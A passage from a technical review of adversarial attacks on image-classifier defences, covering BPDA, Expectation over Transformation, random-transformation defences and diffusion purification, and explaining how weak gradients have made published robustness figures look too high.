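
The approximation never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125, which is close enough to use it in both the forward and backward passes. Its derivative is 3r², where r is the distance from x (the coefficient divided by the quantisation step Q) to the nearest whole number. For a coefficient of 4, the derivative is 0.33 where Q = 12 but only 0.005 where Q = 99, so the gradient steers the attacker away from changes that the compressor would erase. The weakness is that the derivative is zero when a coefficient is an exact multiple of Q, as in a perfectly flat patch.

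They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ten gradient steps, a budget of 7/255 and one wrong class as the target for each image. They built the perturbations with the smooth version and measured success with a real JPEG encoder. The table gives the percentage of images on which the attack reached its target.

| Gradient computed through | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
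|---|---|---|---|---|
| The undefended model | 99.2 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| JPEG at quality 25 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 64.5 |
| All four versions together | 97.2 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 69.1 |

An attacker who ignored the JPEG defence succeeded only 0.1% of the time at quality 25. Attacking all four versions at once, with more weight on whichever was proving hardest to fool, raised the success rate to 69.1%. This was higher than the rate for the attack aimed at quality 25 alone, which shows that ten steps through the exact defence had not found the worst perturbations. An evaluator can therefore overestimate robust accuracy even when using the correct gradient.

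Later versions of differentiable JPEG imitate the real compressor more closely. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) improved on the best earlier version by 3.47 decibels on average and 9.51 under strong compression, reducing squared error by factors of roughly 2 and 9. According to its project page, earlier versions left out other steps that round or limit values, including clipping the output image to the valid pixel range. These omissions matter most at low quality settings, which a defender chooses to make the defence stronger.

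### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common masking was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed to resist a white-box attacker. They left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. They attacked each of the nine under the threat model in its own paper, running 100 to 10,000 steps as needed.

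Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially. In the table, "per pixel" budgets limit how much each pixel value can change, as a fraction of the pixel range, so 0.031 is about 8/255. "Average" budgets limit the root-mean-square change over the whole image.

| Defence | What it does | Form of masking | Images | Budget | Accuracy left |
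|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Recodes pixels as rows of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from distances to neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 5% |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | Compress or rebuild the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005 average | 0% |
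| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Shifts and rescales the image | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | Vanishing or exploding | Handwritten digits | 0.005 average | 55% |
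| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD attacks | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on another model's attacks | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per pixel | 15% |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the image sets and budgets differ. The count of seven also slightly overstates the attackers' success, because it includes local intrinsic dimensionality, which was proposed as a way to study adversarial images and explicitly not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues attacked it without using its gradient. They perturbed images so that the undefended model misclassified them with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as harmless, close to its rate for unmodified images.

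The original evaluation of thermometer encoding used a specially built attack and reported 50% accuracy without adversarial training. BPDA reduced this to 0% at the same perturbation budget. With adversarial training, the reported accuracy was 80%, and BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The developers had trained the network against their own weaker attack, so gradient masking had undermined the training as well as the evaluation. PixelDefend likewise added no robustness to an adversarially trained network.

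Defense-GAN accounts for the partial success. It searches for the generated image closest to the input and passes that image to the classifier. To avoid differentiating through the search, Athalye and colleagues varied the generator's input until its output resembled the original image but fooled the classifier. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, and the attack always succeeded against that idealised version of the defence. The real search is imprecise and often returns a similar image that doesn't fool the classifier. BPDA succeeded on 45% of images against the real system. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore depends on flaws in the search, which is a weak reason to trust the defence.

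### Compression, total variation and quilting

Guo and colleagues thought that quilting, one of their two preferred defences, would be hard to approximate with a differentiable function, because its choice of patches is discrete and it joins them with a cutting algorithm.

Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original result, in which the strongest transformations kept more than 60% accuracy against an attacker who ignored them. They then adapted the attack to each transformation. For JPEG and bit-depth reduction, they used BPDA with the identity function as the approximation. For total-variation minimisation and quilting, they added EOT to handle the randomness, and for cropping they needed only EOT. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class on every image.

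This happened at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, a perturbation 1% as long as the image. The results table in Athalye and colleagues' paper gives the average change as 0.005, but the text gives 0.05. The smaller figure, about 1.3 on the 0–255 scale, is almost certainly right, since typical pixel values are around half the range and 1% of a half is 0.005.

Quilting is hard to differentiate, but this didn't protect it from BPDA, which relies only on the output looking like the input. Both quilting and total-variation minimisation aim for that resemblance. The more faithfully such a defence preserves the picture for the classifier, the better the identity function tends to work as a substitute for it in the attack.

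Athalye and colleagues attacked each transformation separately. They did not test combinations, citing earlier work which found that an ensemble of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. They also note, from correspondence with Guo and colleagues, that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full details of the process. A secret patch database might count as a replaceable secret, which a threat model can allow, but they did not test this.

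The results contradicted Guo and colleagues' argument about differentiability. They had faulted adversarial training for exposing its gradient, but it retained 47% accuracy in the nine-defence study, while their own transformations retained 0%.

### When BPDA is too weak

BPDA's success encouraged defenders to use it in their own evaluations and to treat surviving it as evidence of robustness. Edward Raff and colleagues did this in 2019 with Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies several randomly chosen transformations in random order. They reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. Because some of the transformations have no gradient, they trained a small neural network to imitate each one and used those networks as the substitutes in BPDA.

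In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT and compared several ways of obtaining the gradient. They used 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 40 PGD steps. Every attack averaged over random draws of the transformations, so the attacks differed only in how they obtained the gradient. The table gives the defence's accuracy under each attack, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

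| Gradient used by the attacker | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained stand-ins for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, trained stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

Attacks using the trained stand-ins made BaRT look about twice as robust as attacks using the best available gradient did. The stand-ins were even worse than the identity, which requires no training. Sitawarin and colleagues offer four possible explanations but do not test them separately.

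- The stand-in networks were too local. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels within about 11 positions, while cropping and enlarging a 224×224 image moves pixels much further.
- Training may have settled on poor imitations. All the networks had a mean squared error below 0.01, but on a 0-to-1 scale that still allows a typical error of 0.1, or about 25/255, which is larger than the attacker's whole budget.
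- The networks learned from untouched images, but during the attack most of them received images that other transformations had already altered.
- The gradient has to pass through ten transformations in a row, so one bad stand-in can ruin it.

The last two apply to any long chain of transformations, however well the attacker imitates each step on its own. A failed BPDA attack shows only that the attack found no perturbation with one stand-in. An evaluator should at least compare that stand-in with the identity and use exact gradients wherever they exist. Even 25.2% is only an upper bound, because that attack still used trained stand-ins for the transformations without gradients.

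### Why build a defence that is easy to differentiate?

Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that designers of random-transformation defences use only differentiable transformations. A missing gradient offers little lasting protection and makes the defender's own measurements unreliable. In their comparison, BaRT's non-differentiable transformations made the defence harder to evaluate but not measurably stronger. Removing them left clean accuracy almost unchanged, and measured accuracy under the best attack was 26.1% without them and 25.2% with them.

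For operations that involve rounding, such as JPEG and colour reduction, they built Shin and Song's smooth function into the defence itself. The defender and the attacker then run the same function, so the attacker does not need to approximate the defence.

Their other reason is that a differentiable defence can be combined with adversarial training, which needs good attacks to train on. This has helped less so far. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding adversarial training raised a random-transformation defence's accuracy from 29.9% to 41.3% under their strongest attack, still below the 45.3% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training with no transformations. On Imagenette at 16/255, it raised accuracy only from 6.3% to 8.7%. They suspect that the 50-step attack that was practical during training was too weak, since their full attack keeps improving for more than a thousand steps.

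The advice suits a designer who can choose the transformations, but not a service that already recompresses every upload with a standard JPEG encoder. An evaluator of such a service has to attack through a stand-in and then check every resulting image on the real encoder, as Shin and Song did, because a smooth version without rounding differs slightly from the system users face.

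## Attacking transformations that are random

Some transformations have an exact gradient, but it changes every time the defence runs. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed resizing and padding each image at random. They explained that such defences are appealing because the attacker has to finish the perturbation without knowing which random alteration the defender will apply.

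Randomising the transformation works against an attacker who fits the perturbation to one version of the image. But an attacker who knows the distribution of transformations can run the defence on their own computer as often as they like and look for a single perturbation that works on most draws, so they don't have to guess which one the defence will use.

### Expectation over Transformation

The usual way to find such a perturbation is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make adversarial images that survive changes of angle and viewpoint in the physical world. Athalye and colleagues then used it against random defences.

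If r is the random draw, the attacker wants a perturbation δ that makes the average loss large:

J(δ) = E(r) [ L(f(g_r(x + δ)), y) ]

The distribution of r doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker can differentiate inside the average:

∇J(δ) = E(r) [ ∇L(f(g_r(x + δ)), y) ]

The gradient of the expected loss is therefore the expected gradient. The attacker estimates it by running the defence m times and averaging the results:

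Ĝ = (1/m) · [ ∇L(f(g_r₁(x + δ)), y) + … + ∇L(f(g_rₘ(x + δ)), y) ]

PGD then moves each pixel in the direction given by the sign of Ĝ, and the attacker takes fresh draws at the next step. If the transformation also contains rounding, the attacker uses BPDA within each draw.

Suppose that one pixel's gradient is +3 on half of the draws and −1 on the other half. The mean is +1, so raising the pixel raises the expected loss, but a PGD step that uses a single draw moves the pixel the wrong way half the time. With 16 draws, the average is negative only if three or fewer of them give +3, which happens about 1.1% of the time. If exactly four do, the average is zero and the pixel doesn't move, which happens about 2.8% of the time. The attacker moves the pixel the right way in the remaining 96%.

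*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) gives the general rule that the average of m independent draws has an expected squared error of V/m, where V is the variance of a single-draw gradient. In the example, every draw is 2 away from the mean, so V is 4. Averaging 16 draws reduces the expected squared error to 0.25, which is a typical error of 0.5. Halving the typical error to 0.25 would take 64 draws.

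The same analysis also shows how much protection the secret draw provides. For small changes, an attacker who could see each draw would raise the loss by ε times the average size of the gradient, which is 2ε in the example. An attacker who needs one perturbation for all draws raises it by ε times the size of the average gradient, which is ε. Hiding the draw therefore halves the increase in loss in this example, and more computation cannot change that. Noise in the attacker's gradient estimate also weakens the attack, but more computation removes it. An evaluation that uses too few draws counts both effects as robustness.

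### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues placed this defence in front of ordinary classifiers without retraining them. It reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, to between 97.3% and 99.3% on those that all their networks had classified correctly.

They tested three attackers. One ignored the defence, one attacked a single fixed position, and one attacked 21 fixed combinations of size and position at once. The table gives the accuracy of the defended Inception-v3 network, in per cent.

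| Attack | Defence ignored | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, budget 10/255 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

DeepFool was a poor choice for this test because it searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes. The resulting images lie just over the boundary, so a slight shift can move them back.

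Attacking 21 patterns worked much better than attacking one, which suggested that attacking more would work even better. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns but called it "computationally impossible" and thought it might not converge. In a 2017 competition, they combined the defence with an adversarially trained network and averaged its predictions over 30 patterns. Their entry came second of 107, while the same network without the transformation came 56th.

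Athalye and colleagues found that the 21-pattern attack had overfitted to its patterns. Another experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests the same problem. They restricted the padding to four positions, fitted the attack to three of them and tested it on the fourth. Inception-v3 still classified 70.2% of the Carlini–Wagner images correctly. Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that even one pixel of padding is an effective defence, but an attack that had overfitted to the three positions would give the same result.

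EOT avoids the problem by drawing new patterns at every step. With it, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 8/255, whereas accuracy had previously stayed at 32.8% even at the larger budget of 10/255. They also used a strict criterion, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

One response was to add much more randomness. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) deliberately chose transformations that attackers had already defeated one at a time. Their defence, BaRT, draws on a pool of 25 of these, each with random settings. They expected no single perturbation to work against so many combinations. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, the paper claimed that BaRT raised accuracy under attack from 1.5% to 36%.

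Raff and colleagues attacked BaRT with 40 PGD steps and 40 draws per step. They measured how closely successive gradients aligned by their absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.283 with no transformations and 0.016 with ten. They concluded that PGD was failing because no single perturbation could work across so many transformations.

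Noisy gradient estimates would also be nearly perpendicular from one step to the next. If M is the squared length of the true average gradient and V is the variance of the gradient from a single draw, two independent estimates from m draws each have a cosine similarity of about M/(M + V/m). A similarity of 0.016 with m = 40 implies that V is about 2,500 times M, so the attacker would need roughly 2,500 draws per step to make the noise no larger than the signal. This calculation is rough because successive gradients come from slightly different images and Raff and colleagues computed them through imperfect stand-ins for the transformations. Even so, nearly perpendicular gradients after 40 draws are weak evidence that no effective perturbation exists.

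Sitawarin and colleagues' re-evaluation had already reduced the accuracy of their rebuilt BaRT to 25.2%, using ordinary EOT with exact gradients where possible. They developed their stronger attack on a related defence of their own, which uses only differentiable transformations and sets their strengths by an automatic search for the highest robust accuracy. The version for Imagenette applies 14 transformations per draw from a set of 18. It had 89.0% clean accuracy, and ordinary EOT reduced this only to 70.8% at a budget of 16/255.

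Sitawarin and colleagues first changed the loss. Ordinary EOT computes the cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the losses. When the model gives the right answer a probability of 99.9% on a draw, the gradient of that loss is close to zero, so the draw contributes almost nothing to the average. They instead averaged the model's raw scores, or logits, over the draws, and then maximised the highest wrong score minus the right one. This made the gradients less variable.

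They also borrowed the skip gradient method from attacks that have to transfer to an unseen model, since an attack on a random defence has to transfer to unseen draws of the transformation. Their network, a ResNet, has skip connections that carry a signal past a block of layers unchanged. The method halves the gradient that flows through the blocks, so a larger share comes through the skip connections. The table gives the defence's accuracy in per cent, before any change of optimiser.

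| Attack | 200 steps, 5 draws | 200 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 20 draws | 800 steps, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the cross-entropy losses (ordinary EOT) | 74.8 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 71.7 |
| Cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities | 73.8 | 70.7 | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Score gap, from averaged logits | 70.7 | 66.6 | 62.5 | 58.3 |
| Score gap with the skip gradient method | 66.9 | 62.6 | 59.6 | 51.7 |

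Quadrupling the draws did not improve ordinary EOT but clearly improved the other attacks. An evaluator who saw only the first row might have concluded that the attack had converged and that the defence was about 75% robust.

The optimiser mattered even more. Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, so the attacker keeps using information from earlier draws. The best decay rate varied between settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues used aggregated momentum (AggMo), which runs several rates at once and averages the steps. AggMo without the new loss brought accuracy down to 23%. Without momentum, the new loss and the skip gradient method brought it down to 51%, and all three together brought it down to 6.3%.

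Part of the improvement came from a change that the paper describes only in an appendix. Within each attack step, Sitawarin and colleagues applied the same transformations in the same order for every draw and varied only the transformations' settings. This biases the gradient but makes it less variable, and it cut accuracy under ordinary EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%. They used it in all their attacks except the ordinary EOT baseline, so the baseline in the first row of the table differs from the other attacks in more than its loss.

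The full attack made much less difference on CIFAR-10, where the budget was 8/255, lowering accuracy from 33.8% to 29.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues do not report running it on BaRT itself, so the 6.3% is strong evidence against this type of defence but not a measurement of BaRT.

### When ordinary PGD is enough

The success of EOT led many researchers to assume that an attacker needs it to break random defences. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested this by repeating five published attacks with one draw per step, otherwise changing only the number of steps and the step size.

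| Defence | Published attack, steps × draws | Success | One draw per step, steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detection by added noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

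The published attack on discontinuous activation averaged gradients over random perturbations, even though that defence is not random. The attack on resizing and padding used 200 steps with one random draw each, so it could sample at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns, or 1.6%. The resulting perturbations still worked on fresh draws, so it was unnecessary to attack every pattern, which would also have been impractical.

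Gao and colleagues explain that an iterative attack averages over draws even if it wasn't designed to, because each step uses a new draw. Suppose that 60% of draws give a pixel's gradient the right sign. The pixel then takes three steps the right way for every two the wrong way, so it drifts towards the limit of its budget and hovers, on average, about two steps short of it. With a budget of 8/255, it settles around 6/255 if the steps are 1/255, and around 7.8/255 if they are 0.1/255, though the smaller steps take ten times as long. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that PGD without EOT does better with small steps, while EOT does better with larger ones.

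Taking more steps can't always replace averaging over more draws of the random transformation at each step. For example, a pixel's gradient might be +3 or −1 with equal chance, so its mean is +1. Single-draw PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so its steps on this pixel cancel on average, however long the attack runs. Averaging the gradients from several draws before taking the sign lets the +3s outweigh the −1s.

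EOT helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments when the noise was heavy. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range, about 16 times the attacker's budget of 8/255, and tried to force a chosen wrong answer. A hundred steps with ten noise draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for a thousand steps with one draw each. They recommend that evaluators start with a well-tuned ordinary attack and add EOT afterwards. Otherwise, a defence that plain PGD would have broken may seem to need a specialised attack.

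### Comparing attacks at equal compute

Both heavy-noise attacks used 1,000 gradients, which makes the comparison fair. Gao and colleagues measure an attack's strength as the number of steps, k, times the number of draws per step, m. If an evaluator compares 100 steps of one draw with 100 steps of ten draws, the second attack uses ten times as many gradients, so its advantage might come from the extra computation rather than from averaging.

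The measure counts computation, not elapsed time. If the attacker's hardware has enough memory to process all m draws in parallel, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step can take far less time than one with 1,000 single-draw steps.

Attacks should be compared at equal compute, but this doesn't limit how much compute an attacker may use. Athalye and colleagues argue that taking ten seconds to attack instead of one does not make a defence more robust. An evaluator should therefore keep increasing both k and m until accuracy stops falling.

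The number of draws needed varies widely. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which tests attacks that transfer between defences, five draws worked much better than one, while ten added little and took far longer. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a random defence that trains its input filters to produce conflicting gradients. Raising the number of draws from 5 to 20 lowered its measured accuracy by about 6 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and about 19 points at 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, 6 of those points came from going from 10 to 20 draws, so 20 were probably still too few. The number of steps stayed fixed, so these results show that more computation strengthened the attack, but not that extra draws were the best use of it.

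Accuracy can level off as an attack uses more random draws, even when other attacks would lower it further. Ye and colleagues add noise to each image and train small extra components in the network to cope with it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 74.9% with 5 draws to 68.7% with 30. When they smoothed the noisy image with an edge-preserving filter, it fell only from 80.5% to 79.7%, which they interpret as greater stability. But two other attacks brought the filtered system down to about 76%, roughly four points below where the curve had flattened. One used the identity as a stand-in for the filter and switched the noise off while computing the attack, and the other used no gradients.

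### One draw, a vote, or the worst of several

A perturbed image may fool a random defence on some draws and not on others, so the defence's robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator scores such images. The table gives the chance that an evaluator records a perturbed image as correctly classified, assuming that the defence misclassifies it with probability q on each draw and that all wrong labels count as the same label.

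| Scoring rule | q = 30% | q = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, or the average over many single draws | 70% | 30% |
| Majority vote of 11 draws | 92% | 8% |
| Wrong if any of 11 draws is wrong | 2% | below 0.1% |
| Wrong only if all 11 draws are wrong | above 99.9% | 98% |

The same defence and the same perturbation can score anywhere from 2% to nearly 100%, depending on the rule for counting a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues used the rule that is strictest for the attacker, with ten draws, which makes their 0% accuracy for resizing and padding convincing. High accuracy under that rule would show very little about a defence's strength.

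The vote is part of the defence as well as the scoring. A defence's readout is the rule that turns several random runs into one answer, and the attack should target the readout that users will get. Gao and colleagues took a majority vote over 500 runs in their main experiments. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over 20 runs, because voting lowered clean accuracy and averaging logits lowered robustness. Ordinary EOT averages the losses of separate runs, so it doesn't match that readout.

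Counting any wrong answer as a failure makes sense when a service lets an attacker submit the same image repeatedly and a single mistake is enough to cause harm. Sitawarin and colleagues say this threat model is perhaps more realistic in some settings, but they do not study it and note that the best attack would be very different from EOT. An attacker with many tries can use a perturbation that works only occasionally.

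An evaluator who wants the average result must fix the perturbation before scoring it on fresh random draws. If a perturbation fools the defence on only 5% of draws, an attack that checks it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attack stops at that success, it keeps an image that fails on 95% of later draws. AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks designed mainly for defences without randomness, usually stops at the first wrong answer. Sitawarin and colleagues ran it with ten draws per step on their Imagenette defence and measured 85.5% accuracy on fresh draws. Accuracy fell to 77.3% when they counted an image as misclassified if the defence had got it wrong at least once during the attack. This was still far above the 6.3% accuracy on fresh draws under their own attack.

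## Attacking purification by generative models

A purifier regenerates the whole image with a generative model before the classifier receives it. It does this in many steps, each of which makes fresh random choices and runs a large neural network. An attacker can in principle average over the randomness and differentiate through the steps, but for several years the exact computation seemed too large. Evaluators instead used approximations that made purification look much stronger than it is.

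### How diffusion purification works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, the purifier that most later studies attack. It uses a diffusion model, which is a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures:

1. Add random noise to the input image, up to a chosen level t.
2. Remove the noise a little at a time with the diffusion model, until a clean-looking image remains.
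3. Pass that image to the classifier.

The first step computes

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · z

where z is Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. Suppose that ᾱ is 0.64 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The image keeps 0.8 of its contrast, and every value gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. A perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to about 0.05 per value, a twelfth of the noise, so it is invisible in any single pixel. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Along the direction of the attacker's pattern, the perturbation has a total length of about 2.8, while the noise in that direction still has a standard deviation of only 0.6. Noise alone therefore doesn't erase the pattern, and the denoising has to remove it.

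Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, cite a formula for why this should work. With a perfect denoiser, the probability of getting a purified image x̂ from an input x is proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −ᾱ‖x̂ − x‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ) )

where p(x̂) is the density of natural images. The output should therefore look natural and stay close to the input. Adding more noise weakens the second factor, so the output can drift into another class. In a test at 8/255, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, found that raising the noise from 100 to 150 forward steps increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

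A real denoiser is a neural network with its own weaknesses. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack with accurate gradients mainly exploits the denoiser, which then generates an image that the classifier gets wrong. They describe this in their theorem as the attacker optimising the denoiser's parameters, although in practice the attacker changes only the input.

### Four ways to get the gradient

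*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) names three obstacles for an attacker: vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use, and large randomness. Memory is a problem because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every layer at every denoising step. Randomness adds computation because each attack step has to be repeated over several random draws. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step, on a purifier with 100 denoising steps, has to run 200,000 denoising steps forwards and backwards for a single image.

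BPDA replaces the purifier with a simpler function, often the identity, in the backward pass. This avoids most of the work of computing the gradient and needs little memory. But the purifier generates a new version of the image, so following the approximate gradient may not increase the true loss.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process governed by a differential equation. It recovers the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction, without storing every step. The purifier takes a limited number of discrete steps, so this gradient doesn't exactly match the purifier's own. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) point out that the method depends on the quality of the numerical solver.

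Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process that uses fewer denoising steps during the attack, so that the whole gradient fits in memory. The attacker gets an accurate gradient, but for a shorter purifier than the one under test.

Gradient checkpointing computes the gradient of the real purifier. The forward pass saves only the image and the noise at each step. The backward pass reloads one saved image at a time, reruns that denoising step, and applies the chain rule:

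∂L/∂x_t = (∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t)ᵀ · ∂L/∂x_{t−1}

The computer needs to hold the detailed results of only one step at a time. The price is time, because every step runs twice.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) compared all four in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They attacked DiffPure in front of a WideResNet-28-10, a standard classifier, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each attack used PGD with 20 random draws per step, and they scored the finished images on 50 fresh purifications. They ran the adjoint method on 100 images and the others on 510.

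| Gradient | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 93.33% | 91.67% |
| BPDA | 93.72% | 86.08% |
| Surrogate process | 87.06% | 50.59% |
| Exact, by checkpointing | 93.33% | 41.76% |

The surrogate row is an imperfect comparison because its shorter purifier also had lower clean accuracy. The surrogate attack took about 4 minutes per image and the exact attack took 18. The adjoint method was the weakest attack in this test and also the slowest, at 23 minutes.

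### How DiffPure's score fell

Nie and colleagues originally reported 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with this classifier, using AutoAttack and adjoint gradients. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did worse than AutoAttack, and they took this as direct evidence that gradient masking was not a problem. But the comparison shows only that AutoAttack's approximate gradients were more useful than no gradients, and a much better gradient could still exist.

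In 2023, Kang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 46.88% under their attack. They processed the purifier in segments to save memory and added a second loss that makes its intermediate images deviate from their usual path. Du and colleagues argue that this method still computes an approximate gradient. Using exact gradients and an adaptive step size, they lowered accuracy to 42.75%, close to the 41.76% in the table.

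On ImageNet at 4/255, exact gradients cut DiffPure's accuracy from the originally reported 40.93% to 22% with a ResNet-50, and from 44.39% to 34% with a WideResNet-50-2. Du and colleagues used only 100 images here, so each of their figures could easily be off by several points.

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if it is implemented correctly. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had already used it and concluded that DiffPure was weaker than originally claimed. Kassis and colleagues then found faults in all the earlier checkpointing implementations. One fault came from rounding when a widely used software library converted the time values, so the backward pass could call the denoiser at slightly different times from the forward pass. Other code did not reproduce the forward pass's random noise in the backward pass, which matters for purifiers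 whose guidance depends on that noise. When Kassis and colleagues repeated the 2024 evaluation with corrected gradients, DiffPure's accuracy fell by a further 25 points to 30.86%. In that evaluation, an image counts as misclassified if any of 20 purifications fails, so the figure is not comparable with the 42%.

### Purifiers that follow gradients of their own

Some purifiers improve the image by repeatedly following the gradient of an objective E, such as a score for how unnatural the image is. One update, and its derivative, are

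z′ = z − η∇E(z),  ∂z′/∂z = I − η∇²E(z)

The attacker needs the second derivative ∇²E. PyTorch, the usual software for this work, omits it by default because it treats the inner gradient as a constant, so the derivative of each update becomes the identity, I. An evaluator who thinks they are computing an exact gradient is in effect running BPDA with the identity as the approximation.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier that optimises images using the vision-language model CLIP. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions were 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Restoring the second derivatives reduced both to 0%.

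MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the generation, so without the guidance gradients the attacker has almost no connection between the input and the loss. When Kassis and colleagues restored these gradients, accuracy fell from a reported 92.67% to 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 runs.

The network itself can cause the same problem. Du and colleagues tested an energy-based purifier that takes 1,500 noisy steps towards more natural images. Its original network used a piecewise-linear activation function, whose second derivative is zero wherever it exists. They trained a version with a smooth activation function, and its accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA but 6.08% under an attack using exact gradients. This is strong evidence that the method offers little protection, but the 6.08% was measured on the smooth version. The original's reported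 accuracy was 54.90% under BPDA. To show how far that falls, an attacker would need to transfer perturbations from the smooth version or find another stand-in.

### One run, any run or a majority

DiffPure normally purifies an image once and classifies the result. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that scoring a single run understates the danger from an attacker who can resubmit the same image. It therefore counts an attack as successful if any of several purifications fails.

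Kassis and colleagues report both this worst-case score and a majority vote. They favour the vote as a defence because a random purifier will eventually make a mistake if someone tries often enough. The table gives accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with a larger WideResNet-70-16 and ten purifications per check. The guided purifier is GDMP, which steers the denoising towards the input.

| Gradient | DiffPure, all 10 right | DiffPure, majority | Guided purifier, all 10 right | Guided purifier, majority |
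|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Meant to be exact, earlier code | 36.91% | – | 31.05% | – |
| Exact, corrected code | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |

The worst-case rule understates BPDA's weakness because the purifier's random errors raise any attack's success rate. On DiffPure, BPDA is 16 points behind the exact gradient under that rule and 33 points behind under the majority vote, so the majority vote is the better rule for comparing attacks.

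Du and colleagues control the randomness differently, by saving the perturbed images once the attack is finished and then averaging the classifier's scores over fresh purifications. In three repeated attacks on the same 60 images, measured accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50. When they rescored Kang and colleagues' attack this way, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57% instead of the 46.88% first reported. They warn that recording success at the first wrong answer makes an attack look too strong.

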